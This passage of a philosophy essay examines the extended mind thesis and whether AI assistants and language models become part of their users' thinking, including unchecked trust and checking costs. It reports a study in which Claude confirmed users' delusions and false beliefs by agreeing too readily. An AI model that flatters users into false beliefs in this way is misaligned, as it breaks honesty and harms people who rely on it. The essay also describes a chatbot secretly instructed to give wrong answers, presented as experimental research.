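Their general rule, which philosophers now call the parity principle, is that where a process happens should not affect whether we count it as thinking. If something outside the head does a job that we would readily count as part of a person's thinking if it happened inside the head, then it is part of that person's thinking. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the article, Clark calls this a rule of thumb and adds that the external thing is part of the thinking only while it does that job.

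One could object that people leave the button behind with the computer but take their minds everywhere. Clark and Chalmers partly accept this objection, but they think it shows only that the connection must be reliable. An engineer who always carries a slide rule on his belt has a reliable connection to it. People also lose some of their brain's abilities at times, such as when they are asleep or drunk.

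### Inga and Otto

The Tetris argument is about turning a shape, which takes a second at most. Someone could accept it and still insist that beliefs are in the head. The example of Inga and Otto is meant to show that beliefs can extend outside the head too.

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, and he writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the museum, finds that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there too. The argument about them has five steps:

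1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Most of anyone's beliefs are like this, since people hold them without having them in mind.
2. Her stored information counts as a belief because of its role. It is available when she needs it and, together with her wish to see the exhibition, it explains where she walks.
3. The entry in the notebook plays the same role for Otto.
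4. Its being outside his skin is not by itself a reason to treat it differently.
5. So Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and the entry is part of what that belief consists of.

Clark and Chalmers support this with a second imaginary man, Twin Otto, who once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. He is the same as Otto from the skin inwards, but he walks to 51st Street. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs, and that the difference is in the notebooks. Philosophers such as Hilary Putnam had already argued that what a thought is about can depend on the thinker's surroundings. But in their examples the surroundings mattered because of the thinker's past and did not change how the thinker behaved, whereas Otto's notebook affects which way he walks now.

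The most common reply is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and acquires a belief about the museum when he reads the address. Clark calls this the Otto two-step. He answers that we could equally say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory, but nobody does, because she uses her memory without having beliefs about it. He says Otto uses the notebook in the same way. This answer seems right as long as Otto never wonders about his notebook. If he sometimes suspects that he copied an address wrongly, he has beliefs about the notebook, and the two-step describes him quite well.

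Other differences between Otto and Inga seem less important. Otto, unlike Inga, has to look at a page. Clark and Chalmers compare him with the robot in *The Terminator*, which recalls information by displaying it in its own field of view, and we would still say the robot remembers things. Reading is also slower than remembering, but a person with a slow memory still has beliefs. Clark and Chalmers do not claim that Otto's conscious experience extends into the notebook, and they allow that experience may depend only on what happens inside him.

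### The four conditions

Not every notebook would qualify. Clark and Chalmers name four features of Otto's that make it part of his mind:

- **Constancy:** he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
- **Easy access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** he accepts what he finds there without checking it, as people usually accept their own memories.
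- **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They are unsure about past endorsement, because people may pick up beliefs that they never consciously accepted, for example through subliminal perception. When Clark later restated the conditions, he left it out. He thought the other three gave sensible results. The implant qualifies, a book on a shelf at home does not, and a search engine on a phone fails because people do not automatically believe what it finds. (Whether people treat language models with the same caution is an empirical question, which the evidence on unchecked trust addresses.)

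Other people can also qualify, though rarely. Clark and Chalmers cite a newspaper story about the basketball coach John Wooden, who attended 36 consecutive college finals with his wife, Nell. He hardly ever remembered names, so Nell, who hardly ever forgot them, recognised people for him in the crowded lobbies. Her role resembles that of the landlord's hired expert in Brey's account, but Wooden probably had no reason to question his wife's motives.

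The four conditions describe how a person treats a resource and don't require the resource to be accurate. Twin Otto's mistaken entry satisfies all of them. The conditions also don't give the user much protection. If Otto trusted his notebook less and checked every entry, he would have better control over it, but the case for calling it part of his mind would be weaker.

### Whether the conditions admit too much

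Robert Rupert, a philosopher who rejects the extended mind, argues in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) that the first three conditions would count far too many things as beliefs. In his example, Otto has a telephone and knows how to reach directory assistance. The operator is always available, is easy to reach, and gives him numbers that he accepts without question. By the first three conditions, Otto already believes the correct number of every person in the directory, including people he has never heard of. Rupert reasonably thinks this is absurd.

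Clark's reply about search engines does not help here, because people may be wary of what they read online but hardly ever doubt a telephone number from directory assistance. Clark suggested elsewhere that an external resource must also be tailored to its user. Rupert responds by imagining Otto as a king who orders his subjects to compile a directory for his personal use. The directory would be tailored to him, but he still would not know the numbers.

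Requiring past endorsement solves the problem, because Otto has never consciously accepted a stranger's number. But Rupert thinks the requirement gives what is inside the person a special status, because conscious acceptance happens there. If nothing becomes part of the mind until a conscious process in the head has approved it, the notebook begins to look like something the mind uses rather than part of it. He grants that this is not a contradiction, because the thesis says only that some parts of a mind are external. But it makes the thesis less attractive, and Clark and Chalmers have to either keep a condition they doubt or accept that Otto has beliefs nobody would say he has.

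### Coupling and constitution

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think the mistake comes earlier. Their *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke that asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answers, on Clark's behalf, that it was coupled to the mathematician. They call the mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is concluding that an object is part of a thinker because it is closely connected to the thinker. Nerve cells, for example, are closely connected to the muscles they control but are not part of them.

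Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, consider someone cutting thick branches with lopping shears. We can treat the person and the shears as one system, but that gives us no reason to think that muscular processes extend into the shears. Muscles work through proteins such as actin and myosin, while shears work through levers and wedges. Adams and Aizawa think a notebook relates to thinking as the shears relate to muscle. If they are right, bodily and cognitive tools are alike in that both add to what a person can do without becoming part of the process they help.

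They accept the parity principle, agreeing that a process could count as thinking wherever it happened. They point out that digestion crosses the boundary of the body in some spiders, which inject enzymes into their prey and suck out the partly digested contents. But they argue that thinking has turned out to be more like muscular contraction, which happens inside the body.

Deciding whether thinking can extend into external systems requires some way of telling which processes count as thinking. Two criteria have been proposed. The first is that thinking involves content that does not depend on convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because English speakers use those marks that way, whereas nobody had to agree on what a state of Inga's brain would mean. The second is that mental processes follow regularities of their own. For example, people remember the beginning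 and end of a list better than the middle, and we would not expect a notebook to show the same pattern.

Clark answers the point about content by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words, which they call up and read when they want to remember something. The words have their meaning by convention, yet we would surely count the pictures as part of the Martians' memory. He also argues that a mental image of overlapping circles, of the kind used in logic, can be part of someone's thinking although convention determines what the overlap means. Adams and Aizawa reply that convention determines what circles on paper mean, but something else may determine what a mental image of them means. This is a fair reply to the circles example, but it is weaker against the Martian example, because the Martians have to read their stored words much as Otto reads his.

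As for the regularities, Clark suspects that processes in the head differ from one another as much as they differ from the use of a notebook. For example, conscious seeing and the vision that guides a hand towards a cup may well involve quite different computations. He adds that geochemistry is a respectable subject even though geology and chemistry have separate methods. Adams and Aizawa answer that he has not identified any regularity that covers both brains and tools. The dispute can't be settled without better evidence from psychology.

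The charge of fallacy is partly justified. Clark and Chalmers say that removing the external part of a coupled system makes performance drop, just as removing part of the brain would. But a drop in performance shows only that the system depended on the part. People also perform badly without oxygen, which is not part of their thinking. The argument about Otto relies instead on the role of the notebook entry. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred) and Maher likewise deny that the main argument commits the fallacy. They think it leaves open when thinking spreads across a coupled system, and they answer that it does so only when the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it does with meanings. A man with a notebook might pass this test, but it is unclear what it would mean for a man and a company's software to take responsibility together.

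### The embedded view

Rupert's alternative to the extended mind, the embedded view, keeps most of what is attractive about it. On this view, thinking depends very heavily on external things, and in ways that psychologists did not expect, but it happens inside the organism. For example, someone who enters a room where the only other living thing is her best friend can find the friend by looking for something that moves, without comparing everything in the room with a detailed mental picture of the friend. The room makes her task easier, but on the embedded view it isn't part of her mind.

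The philosopher Michael Wheeler explains the difference with a jigsaw puzzle. Both views accept that people solve jigsaws partly by moving the pieces around. On the embedded view, the pieces only help the person think. If solving the jigsaw is a case of extended thinking, Wheeler says, the pieces are part of the thinking, in the same basic sense as the person's neurones.

Rupert argues that if both views explain the facts equally well, we should prefer the one that changes less of what we already accept. He also denies that something must be part of thinking just because we cannot fully understand thinking without it. A historian cannot fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

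Rupert then argues that internal and external memory are different kinds of thing. People follow a conversation by keeping a running record of it in their heads. Someone who tried to keep that record on paper would ruin the conversation by writing frantically and flipping back through the pages. Rupert was answering the philosopher Mark Rowlands, who had claimed that working memory, the kind people use from moment to moment, is largely external. The example is a strong objection to Rowlands's claim but a weaker one to the case of Otto, whose notebook holds addresses for weeks and who may have plenty of time to look them up.

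Clark's reply to Rupert, *Curing Cognitive Hiccups*, argues that the embedded view, not the extended view, obscures things. But both views predict the same behaviour in the Otto case, so no experiment on Otto could decide between them. The embedded view seems safer for anyone who wants to claim no more than the evidence supports.

### Devices that do what no brain can

The parity principle is easiest to apply when a device does something that brains also do. For example, Otto's notebook stores addresses, as Inga's memory does. But some programs find patterns in more data than anyone could read in a lifetime, and no ordinary mental process is comparable. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) conclude in *AI Extenders* that the argument from parity fails in such cases.

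"Fails" may be a little strong. Under the principle, we need only consider what we would say if the process happened in a head, and we can imagine a Martian's head in which it does. In *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, Vold and Hernández-Orallo regard this as a roundabout way to defend a claim that supporters of the extended mind should be able to make directly. Relying on our reactions is also a problem, because the principle applies when we would call something thinking without hesitation, and we might well hesitate over an alien ability.

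They also worry that parity makes the healthy human mind the standard. Parity then suits devices that make up for a deficit, as Otto's notebook does, better than devices that give people new abilities. Kapp's and McLuhan's theories met a similar difficulty with the electric lamp.

Later defenders of the extended mind therefore argue instead that internal and external parts can form a single system because they contribute different things and work closely together, whether or not they resemble each other. Multiplying 347 by 957 on paper illustrates this, although Adams and Aizawa use the example to defend the opposite conclusion. The sheet of paper keeps the columns straight and holds the digits to carry, which people find hard to do in their heads. The person supplies the multiplication tables and knows what to do next.

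If likeness no longer matters, these philosophers need to say how closely the parts must work together. Vold and Hernández-Orallo broadly adopt Richard Heersmink's proposal, which lists eight dimensions, including how information flows between person and device, how reliable and durable the connection is, how far the person trusts the device, how easily the person uses and understands it, and how closely it fits that person. Each dimension is a matter of degree and describes the relation between a person and a device, so the same phone could be well integrated with its owner and hardly at all with her brother.

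This approach deals with new abilities much better than parity does. It answers Rupert less well, since he could accept every fact about how closely the person and the paper work together and still call the relationship heavy dependence. It also means there may be no definite point at which a device becomes part of someone's mind.

### AI extenders

Hernández-Orallo and Vold wanted a category for AI systems that people think with, as opposed to systems that work on their own. They define a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, whose coupling to a person enables, helps or improves thinking. They add that when the element is absent, the person loses at least as much as it provided. In a later chapter, Vold and Hernández-Orallo specify that an AI extender is one in which AI is directly responsible for the ability the person gains. A paper notebook from an online shop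 would not qualify just because the shop's software had recommended it.

The definition of an extender leaves out several other ways of thinking better. Drugs are excluded because they act inside the brain. A learned rule of thumb is excluded too, because it is in the person's head. Handing a novel to a translation program doesn't count either, because that is delegation.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold use a notation for these distinctions in which A is the person and E is the external element. In their example, A is a woman who knows some Portuguese and has to translate letters into English, and E is a translation program.

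| Notation | Meaning | The translator |
|---|---|---|
| A[E] | A person extended by a system | She works through each letter with the program, corrects sentences that make no sense, and knows where it tends to go wrong |
| A + E | A person working beside a system | She translates half of the letters in her usual way, and the program translates the rest |
| A ← E | A person replaced by a system | The program translates all the letters, and nobody asks her |
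| AE | A person who has learned the system's method | She has picked up good phrases from the program and now uses them without it |
| A[∅] | A person whose extender is gone | The program stops working, and she has to translate alone |

If she knows even a little Portuguese, she and the program together can do much better than either could alone. The program's lack of independence matters, because otherwise she would be collaborating with it. The same program can appear in several rows of the table, depending on how she uses it.

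The notation also makes it possible to write out the test in the definition. Let q stand for how well the translator does her work. The benefit of the program is q(A[E]) − q(A), where A is the woman before she ever used it. The loss when it disappears is q(A[E]) − q(A[∅]). The definition requires the loss to be at least as large as the benefit, which simplifies to

q(A[∅]) ≤ q(A).

Suppose she used to get 60 sentences in 100 right, and gets 90 right with the program. If she gets 60 right when it breaks down, the program was an extender and her own ability is unchanged. If she gets 50 right, she has suffered atrophy, meaning her unaided ability has fallen below its earlier level. If she gets 70 right, she has learned something, and by a strict reading the program was never an extender, even though she gets 20 fewer sentences right without it. That reading seems too strict, since most people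 learn a little from the tools they use. It would be more sensible to say that the program extended her to the degree that her improvement depended on it.

The notation applies equally to a cane. A blind man who drops his cane halfway across a road is in the condition A[∅], and so is a traveller whose phone dies before she reaches the clinic. Hernández-Orallo and Vold stress that the danger in such cases comes from the person being left without the extender, though both the extender and the extended person may have worked well until then.

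Otto's notebook stores what he wrote in it, while an AI extender carries out tasks such as recognising faces or understanding speech, so Vold and Hernández-Orallo think the extender is more like Nell Wooden than like a notebook. An AI extender can also learn about its user and adapt to her, which a spade or a cane cannot do.

The definition does not require the extended thinker to be human. *ChatGPT, extended*, a 2025 article, describes a language model that answers questions about the extended mind by looking up passages in a separate store of Clark's works. The article then applies Clark's own question to this case and considers whether the store is part of the model.

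### How much depends on the metaphysics

Vold and Hernández-Orallo hold that an AI extender is literally part of a person's mind, and that this distinguishes it from an assistant and matters for ethics and policy. Rupert would reject the claim that the extender is part of the mind, but he could accept their test, which concerns only the benefits a person loses when someone takes the device away.

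If the embedded view is right, the woman on her way to the clinic does all her thinking inside her own head. Even so, a wrong bus number is just as hard to notice, the company can still change the assistant, and she still hasn't learned the route. These problems depend on what the assistant does and how she uses it, so they would be just as serious if the assistant were part of her mind.

If a person's mind can extend into external objects, damaging those objects could sometimes count as harming the person. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter as much as interfering with the person. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, report that other philosophers have gone further, comparing the deliberate destruction of a phone that is part of someone's mind to an assault on the brain. If the embedded view is right,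 someone who burns Otto's notebook destroys his property but leaves his mind intact.

But the harm to Otto need not be any smaller if the notebook isn't part of his mind. Snatching a blind man's cane in the middle of a road is far worse than stealing an umbrella because he depends on the cane and losing it there puts him in danger, whether or not it is part of him. The extended view also doesn't make every interference serious. Tearing an old shopping list out of Otto's notebook would hardly be an assault, even if the list were part of his mind.

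Whether an AI system is part of its user's mind does not automatically settle who is responsible for its results. Clowes and colleagues imagine a recruitment consultant, Janet, who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate between candidates. They think the embedded view directs attention to the system's developer, while the extended view makes the decisions Janet's own. But someone who carelessly uses a separate tool is still to blame for the results, and a developer who had put a prejudice into Janet's mind would surely bear much of the responsibility.

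Rules that depended on what counts as part of a person's mind would also be hard to apply. Clowes and colleagues describe an employee of a cloud company who wants to respect the privacy of customers' extended minds. To find out whether a file is part of a customer's mind, the employee would have to learn how often the customer consults it and whether he trusts it, which would mean watching him. If integration is a matter of degree, even that might not settle the question. It would be easier to ask how much a person depends on a device and what would happen if it failed.

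Whether a device is part of a person's mind or only a tool, the constancy condition indicates how often she relies on it, and the automatic endorsement condition indicates how likely she is to miss its mistakes. If Otto's notebook listed the wrong address, he would go there just as confidently in either case.

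## Relying on an extension without checking it

Otto's wrong address is a case of unchecked trust, the first of the four problems people raise about extended thinking. It suggests an argument that extending thinking is less safe than extending the body. The version below is a reconstruction that combines Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic endorsement with what we know about hand tools, so it shouldn't be attributed to any one philosopher.

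1. A resource becomes part of a person's thinking only if she accepts what it delivers without checking it.
2. If she accepts it without checking, its errors become her own false beliefs.
3. When a hand tool goes wrong, its user can usually see or feel the error, but a false belief does not feel false.
4. So extending thinking removes a safeguard that people keep when they extend the body.

### How far the premises hold

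The first premise gives a condition for counting as part of someone's thinking, not an effect on the person. If Otto began checking every entry in his notebook and later stopped, the notebook would fail the condition and then meet it again, but becoming part of his mind would not have caused either change in his habits. So "removes" is too strong a word for the conclusion. The premise shows only that users have already stopped checking any resource that qualifies.

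People also accept many things unchecked that no one counts as part of their thinking, such as the phone numbers given out by the directory operator in Rupert's example. The concern therefore applies to unchecked reliance in general.

The condition that a person relies on an extension "without checking" has to allow for occasional doubt, because people sometimes doubt their own memory, which is supposed to be the model for automatic endorsement. A woman who remembers locking her front door may still go back and try the handle. If she remembers that a friend lives at number 400, but the street has only thirty houses, she will doubt that memory.

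The second premise is more secure, although it applies differently on the two views of the mind. On the extended view, Twin Otto believes the museum is on 51st Street before he opens his notebook, so every wrong entry is a false belief, even one he never reads again. On the embedded view, he acquires the false belief when he reads the entry.

However, other people may catch an error that the user misses. Clowes and colleagues discuss a system that tells people about works of art using DBpedia, a machine-readable version of Wikipedia. A user could reasonably accept what it tells her without checking, because so many people read Wikipedia that someone is likely to notice a factual mistake and correct it. Usually only one person sees an AI assistant's answer, so nobody else can catch a mistake in it. The developer can test how often the assistant is right, but this won't correct a wrong bus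 number it has already given someone.

The third premise is about hand tools as well as beliefs, and hand tools can have hidden faults too, so hidden error is not a new kind of problem. A climbing rope, for example, can be damaged inside while its sheath looks and feels sound. Climbers can't rely on feeling the damage while they climb, so they keep a record of falls and retire old ropes.

A false belief almost by definition does not feel false, because someone who realises that a belief is false no longer holds it. But people hold beliefs with more or less confidence, and someone who is less confident might check. People also discover many of their false beliefs eventually. The woman who copied down the wrong house number on Monday found out on Thursday, when she went to the wrong door. A cane user who misjudges a kerb finds out at the next step. But some beliefs, such as a belief about what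 a friend secretly thinks of you, may never be tested.

The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that the concern is greater in degree, because errors in tools for thinking often stay hidden longer than errors in tools for moving. Ordinary memory has the same weakness, so Otto loses no safeguard by relying on a notebook instead of his failing memory. He would be foolish to stop using the notebook merely because a cane gives quicker feedback.

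### Tools that disappear and tools that nobody can inspect

How long an error stays hidden depends partly on how much the user notices about the tool and how much she can find out about it. Writers use "transparent" for both, though they are separate matters. In *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, Wheeler distinguishes a tool that is transparent in use, meaning that the user does not notice it while working with it, from a device whose inner workings someone understands. A hammer is transparent in use for a skilled carpenter. A tool is opaque on reflection if its user cannot find out how it works, or what aims are built into it, even when she tries.

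A tool that people stop noticing as they use it isn't always easy to understand, and the reverse is also true. A good cane goes unnoticed in use, and anyone can see how it works by looking at it. A cane with a loose tip keeps distracting its user but is still easy to understand. A navigation app can go unnoticed even though its user has no way to find out why it recommends one route over another.

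Wheeler is most concerned about devices like the app. When the head of Heidegger's hammer works loose, the fault interrupts the carpenter, but a wrong answer from an AI system may not interrupt the user. Wheeler describes interruptions ranging from a slightly weak clutch, which a driver makes up for almost without thinking, to a recurring engine fault, which may need a mechanic who knows how engines work. Many designers try to get rid of interruptions altogether, and a well-known book on web design is called *Don't Make Me Think*.

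Wheeler's example is a shopping trolley. Researchers had built a real one, the iCart, whose handle displayed which of three health categories a product belonged to, and it changed what shoppers did. Wheeler imagines a later version that has learned its categories through deep learning, a method in which a many-layered network finds patterns in examples. Such networks sometimes classify things differently from people. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues altered pictures of cars so slightly that people could see no difference, but a network that had classified the originals correctly no longer classified the altered pictures as cars. Wheeler expects that the imagined trolley would sometimes show the wrong category for a food, and that the shopper would change her choice without noticing.

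The trolley is a thought experiment, and it may overstate how often this would happen. Szegedy and colleagues designed their pictures to fool the network, so we can infer little from them about how it would do with ordinary groceries. A coloured light also may not disappear from attention as a cane does, since a shopper has to look at it. Wheeler leaves open how far such devices can become transparent, though he points out that people are unaware of most of the sorting and inference that their own brains do. His main point doesn't depend on complete transparency, because a wrong colour looks just like a right one and shopping goes as smoothly with either.

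Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, describe the same contrast as seeing through a technology and seeing into it. They divide what a person might see into three parts. The first is information about the system, such as its algorithms and training data. The second is its material side, including its energy use and the labour behind it. The third is how using it affects the user, such as the effect of satellite navigation on her ability to find her way. Only the first helps much in spotting a wrong answer, but for some systems even the designers can't explain exactly how the system produced a particular output.

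The two kinds of transparency seem to conflict because a person can't concentrate on the street and the app at once, but she can attend to them at different times, as a climber inspects a rope before climbing. If a system is opaque, she can't check how it reached a result, but she can still check the result if she has something to compare it with. The woman on her way to the clinic, for example, doesn't know how the assistant picked her bus, but she can compare its answer with the timetable at the stop.

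### A dilemma for language models

A notebook holds what its owner put in it, but language models, the systems behind most AI assistants, produce answers that their users have never seen, which makes automatic endorsement harder to defend. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out the resulting tension in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. If a person checks what a language model tells her, the model fails Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic endorsement, and she is only consulting it. If she doesn't check, the model may meet the condition and count as part of her thinking, but she is then accepting answers that she has good reason to doubt.

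Part of their evidence is that language models estimate their own reliability poorly. They cite a 2024 study in which Xiong and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in their answers. The ratings were mostly between 80 and 100 per cent, whether or not the answers were right. Newer models may do better. Still, a person usually has some idea of what she tends to forget, while an assistant that sounds equally sure of everything gives her no sign of where it is likely to be wrong.

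One reply is to drop the condition that the user endorse the output automatically. Margondai and colleagues prefer Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition of an AI extender, which does not require this. The translator who corrects her program's sentences is a clear case of an extended person, even though she checks them constantly. This reply also avoids most of Rupert's objection about the directory, because the program adds to what the translator can do and need not store any beliefs for her. But without the condition, the definition does not explain when a language model's output counts as something its user believes.

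Another option is to weaken the condition, so that a person accepts the output as long as nothing seems wrong. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on and doesn't question it when everything seems to be going well. People treat their memories in much the same way. This is fairly safe for the driver, because she will soon notice if the app sends her to a closed road or into a river. It is less safe for someone who asks about a medicine she has never heard of, since a wrong answer may look normal to her. Even the driver may not recognise a poor route, because she would be nearly lost without the app.

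A person could also check an extension in advance. The woman going to the clinic might ask the assistant about twenty journeys she knows well and, if it does well, automatically endorse its later answers about buses. She would be scrutinizing the decision to rely on the assistant instead of each answer. This works only if the journeys she tests resemble the ones she asks about later. Margondai and colleagues call the abilities of AI systems "jagged", because a system can exceed experts at one task and fail at another that looks no harder. An assistant that is reliable about city buses may be unreliable about night buses, and the company may have changed the program since she tested it.

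These replies make the dilemma less serious for the theory of extended thinking, because a person can check a resource in some way and still think with it. They don't settle how much she ought to check.

### When it is reasonable not to check

A simple calculation shows what checking is worth. Let m be the probability that a system is right, and let d be the share of its errors that the user catches and corrects. Suppose for the moment that she never rejects a right answer. Her accuracy is then

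m + (1 − m)d.

The first term is the share of answers that were right from the start, and the second is the share that were wrong and that she corrects. If the assistant gets 90 of 100 bus questions right, m is 0.9. If she corrects half of the ten errors, her accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If she corrects none, it is 0.90.

She gains five right answers in 100, but she has to check all 100, because she doesn't know in advance which ten are wrong. That is 20 checks for each error she avoids. If a check takes one minute and a wrong bus costs her half an hour, she spends 20 minutes to save 30, and checking is worthwhile. If it takes two minutes, she spends 40 minutes to save 30 and would do better to get on the bus. In general, checking pays when

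c < (1 − m)dL,

where c is the cost of a check and L is the loss from an error. If the question is about the dose of a medicine, L may be so large that 20 checks are a bargain.

Relying on an extension without checking it can be reasonable even when errors are fairly common, if the alternative is worse. Someone who would choose the right bus only 60 times in 100 on her own does better accepting all of the assistant's answers than ignoring it. If she knows so little about buses that d is close to zero, checking the answers herself achieves almost nothing, though she could still ask a driver.

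Checking can also do harm. Suppose she rejects a share r of the right answers and replaces them with wrong ones. Her accuracy becomes

m(1 − r) + (1 − m)d.

With m = 0.9, d = 0.5 and r = 0.1, her accuracy is 0.81 + 0.05 = 0.86, lower than the 0.9 she would have had by accepting everything. Checking is more likely to reduce accuracy when the system is better, because there are more right answers to reject and fewer errors to catch. At m = 0.99, a user who still catches half of the errors has to make 200 checks, on average, to avoid one error. Users of a very good system may therefore have sensible reasons to stop checking, and they will then accept its few remaining errors.

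The calculation treats all errors alike and assumes they are spread evenly. An assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time might be right about every bus in the city and wrong about every bus in the surrounding villages, so the average would badly mislead a villager who relied on it.

### An experiment with wrong answers

One recent set of experiments measured d for real users. In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), people answered seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

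In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, 121 people answered questions alone and 238 had a chatbot, GPT-4o, on the same screen, which they could use as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the right answer to some questions and a tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation. About half of its answers were wrong.

People opened the chat on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of the right answers and 79.8 per cent of the wrong ones. Those who worked alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right where it was accurate and only 31.5 per cent right where it was faulty. The chatbot group was also more confident, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those working alone, and its confidence did not fall significantly as the number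 of faulty answers rose.

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical acceptance of such answers "cognitive surrender". Across all their experiments, with 1,372 people, those who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 73.2 per cent of the time, rejected it but still got the question wrong 7.1 per cent of the time, and corrected it 19.7 per cent of the time, so d was about 0.2. In the second experiment, d fell to 0.062 among people who had only 30 seconds for each question. In the third, it rose to 0.371 among people who received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. If a system was right 90 per cent of the time and nobody rejected its right answers, these three values would give accuracies of 0.920, 0.906 and 0.937.

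But people in the first experiment also overrode 7.3 per cent of the right answers, along with 20.2 per cent of the wrong ones. If they overrode answers at the same rates with a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would get at most about 85 per cent of the questions right, less than if they accepted every answer. This is only an illustration, since they would probably behave differently with a better system. It does suggest that telling people to be more sceptical will not help much unless they also get better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The money and feedback in the third experiment seem to have helped people do this, since they followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

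The figure of 79.8 per cent probably overstates how much people deferred to the chatbot. Its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of for themselves, and those working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Some of the people counted as following the chatbot may have reached the same wrong answer before they opened it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence of harm, because the faulty answers were assigned at random. Across the chatbot's right and wrong answers, people who had it averaged about 51 per cent, so they did no worse on average than people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time.

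In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every question. They were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong, so their confidence did not reliably indicate its errors. It was still a weak guide to their own accuracy, since a rating ten points higher went with 22 per cent better odds of being right.

Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from people's answers, without observing whether they had tried to check the chatbot. Someone who thought hard about its explanation and found it convincing would therefore count as having surrendered. Participants answered short puzzles designed to mislead them, in a single session, and had no time to learn what the chatbot was good at. Someone who started using a chatbot a few minutes earlier is also hard to compare with Otto, who has relied on his notebook for years. Since no group used a hand tool, the experiments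 can't show that people check bodily tools any more carefully.

### False beliefs in ordinary use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead analysed 1.5 million real conversations that people had with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, work for Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations and rated them from "none" to "severe" for several kinds of risk. One was the risk that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information.

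This risk was severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048 per cent, users showed signs of having taken on a false belief, such as acting on it. These rates are low, but at the first rate an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe risk, including the risk that users would hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude, was present in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to how far personal questions involve the user's values. Part of the reason may also be that programmers can run the code to see whether it works.

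Claude misled these users by agreeing too readily with what they already believed, including elaborate stories about being watched or persecuted, and only seldom by inventing facts. The typical user came looking for confirmation, got it, and built further beliefs on it. This is more like Otto rereading his own mistaken entry than like accepting a wrong bus number, except that Otto's notebook contains no emphatic assurance that he is right. Such a user could not catch the error by checking Claude's answer against her own opinion, because the two agree.

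The researchers couldn't measure how often people rely on Claude without checking, because they saw each conversation separately and couldn't tell whether a user looked something up afterwards or reconsidered the next day. For this reason, they think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. The ratings are also fairly rough. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human rater's judgement, but there were only four levels. The results come from one company's assistant, and the researchers didn't compare them with what people come to believe when they talk to friends or search the web.

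A separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down gives some support to the argument's third premise. Conversations in which users appeared to have taken on false beliefs received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Those in which users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me", received a much smaller share. The method partly explains this contrast, because the researchers often identified the second group by its expressions of regret. The first group's high ratings don't have this problem, and they fit the main sample, in which most users who had adopted a false belief went on believing it.

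## When other people can read or change the extension

Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers because the experimenters had secretly instructed it to. Someone with worse motives could do the same to an extension that a person relies on every day. Clowes and colleagues describe a case in which an intruder opens Otto's notebook while he is asleep and changes the museum's address from 53rd Street to 43rd Street. The next time Otto wants to see an exhibition, he walks to the wrong street.

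On the extended view, the intruder has changed one of Otto's beliefs without touching or speaking to him, while on the embedded view the belief changes only when Otto reads the altered page. The philosopher Brie Gertler offers a third account. She accepts that the notebook is as much a part of Otto's mind as his stored beliefs, but thinks that only present thoughts, sensations and desires are mental in the full sense. Stored beliefs are mental only because they can come to mind or influence what does.

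Otto goes to the wrong street under all three accounts. Gertler's account doesn't by itself imply that the intrusion is less serious, because secretly altering a memory in someone's brain would be seriously wrong even if stored memories were not fully mental.

### Implanting and erasing beliefs

In *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, Carter (2020) distinguishes implanting a belief, which he calls acquisition manipulation, from erasing one, which he calls eradication manipulation. Eradication includes blocking a thought from having any effect. He thinks either kind of manipulation can violate a person's freedom of thought if it bypasses her own faculties. By his test, an implanted belief is not properly hers if she played no part in acquiring it and cannot easily give it up.

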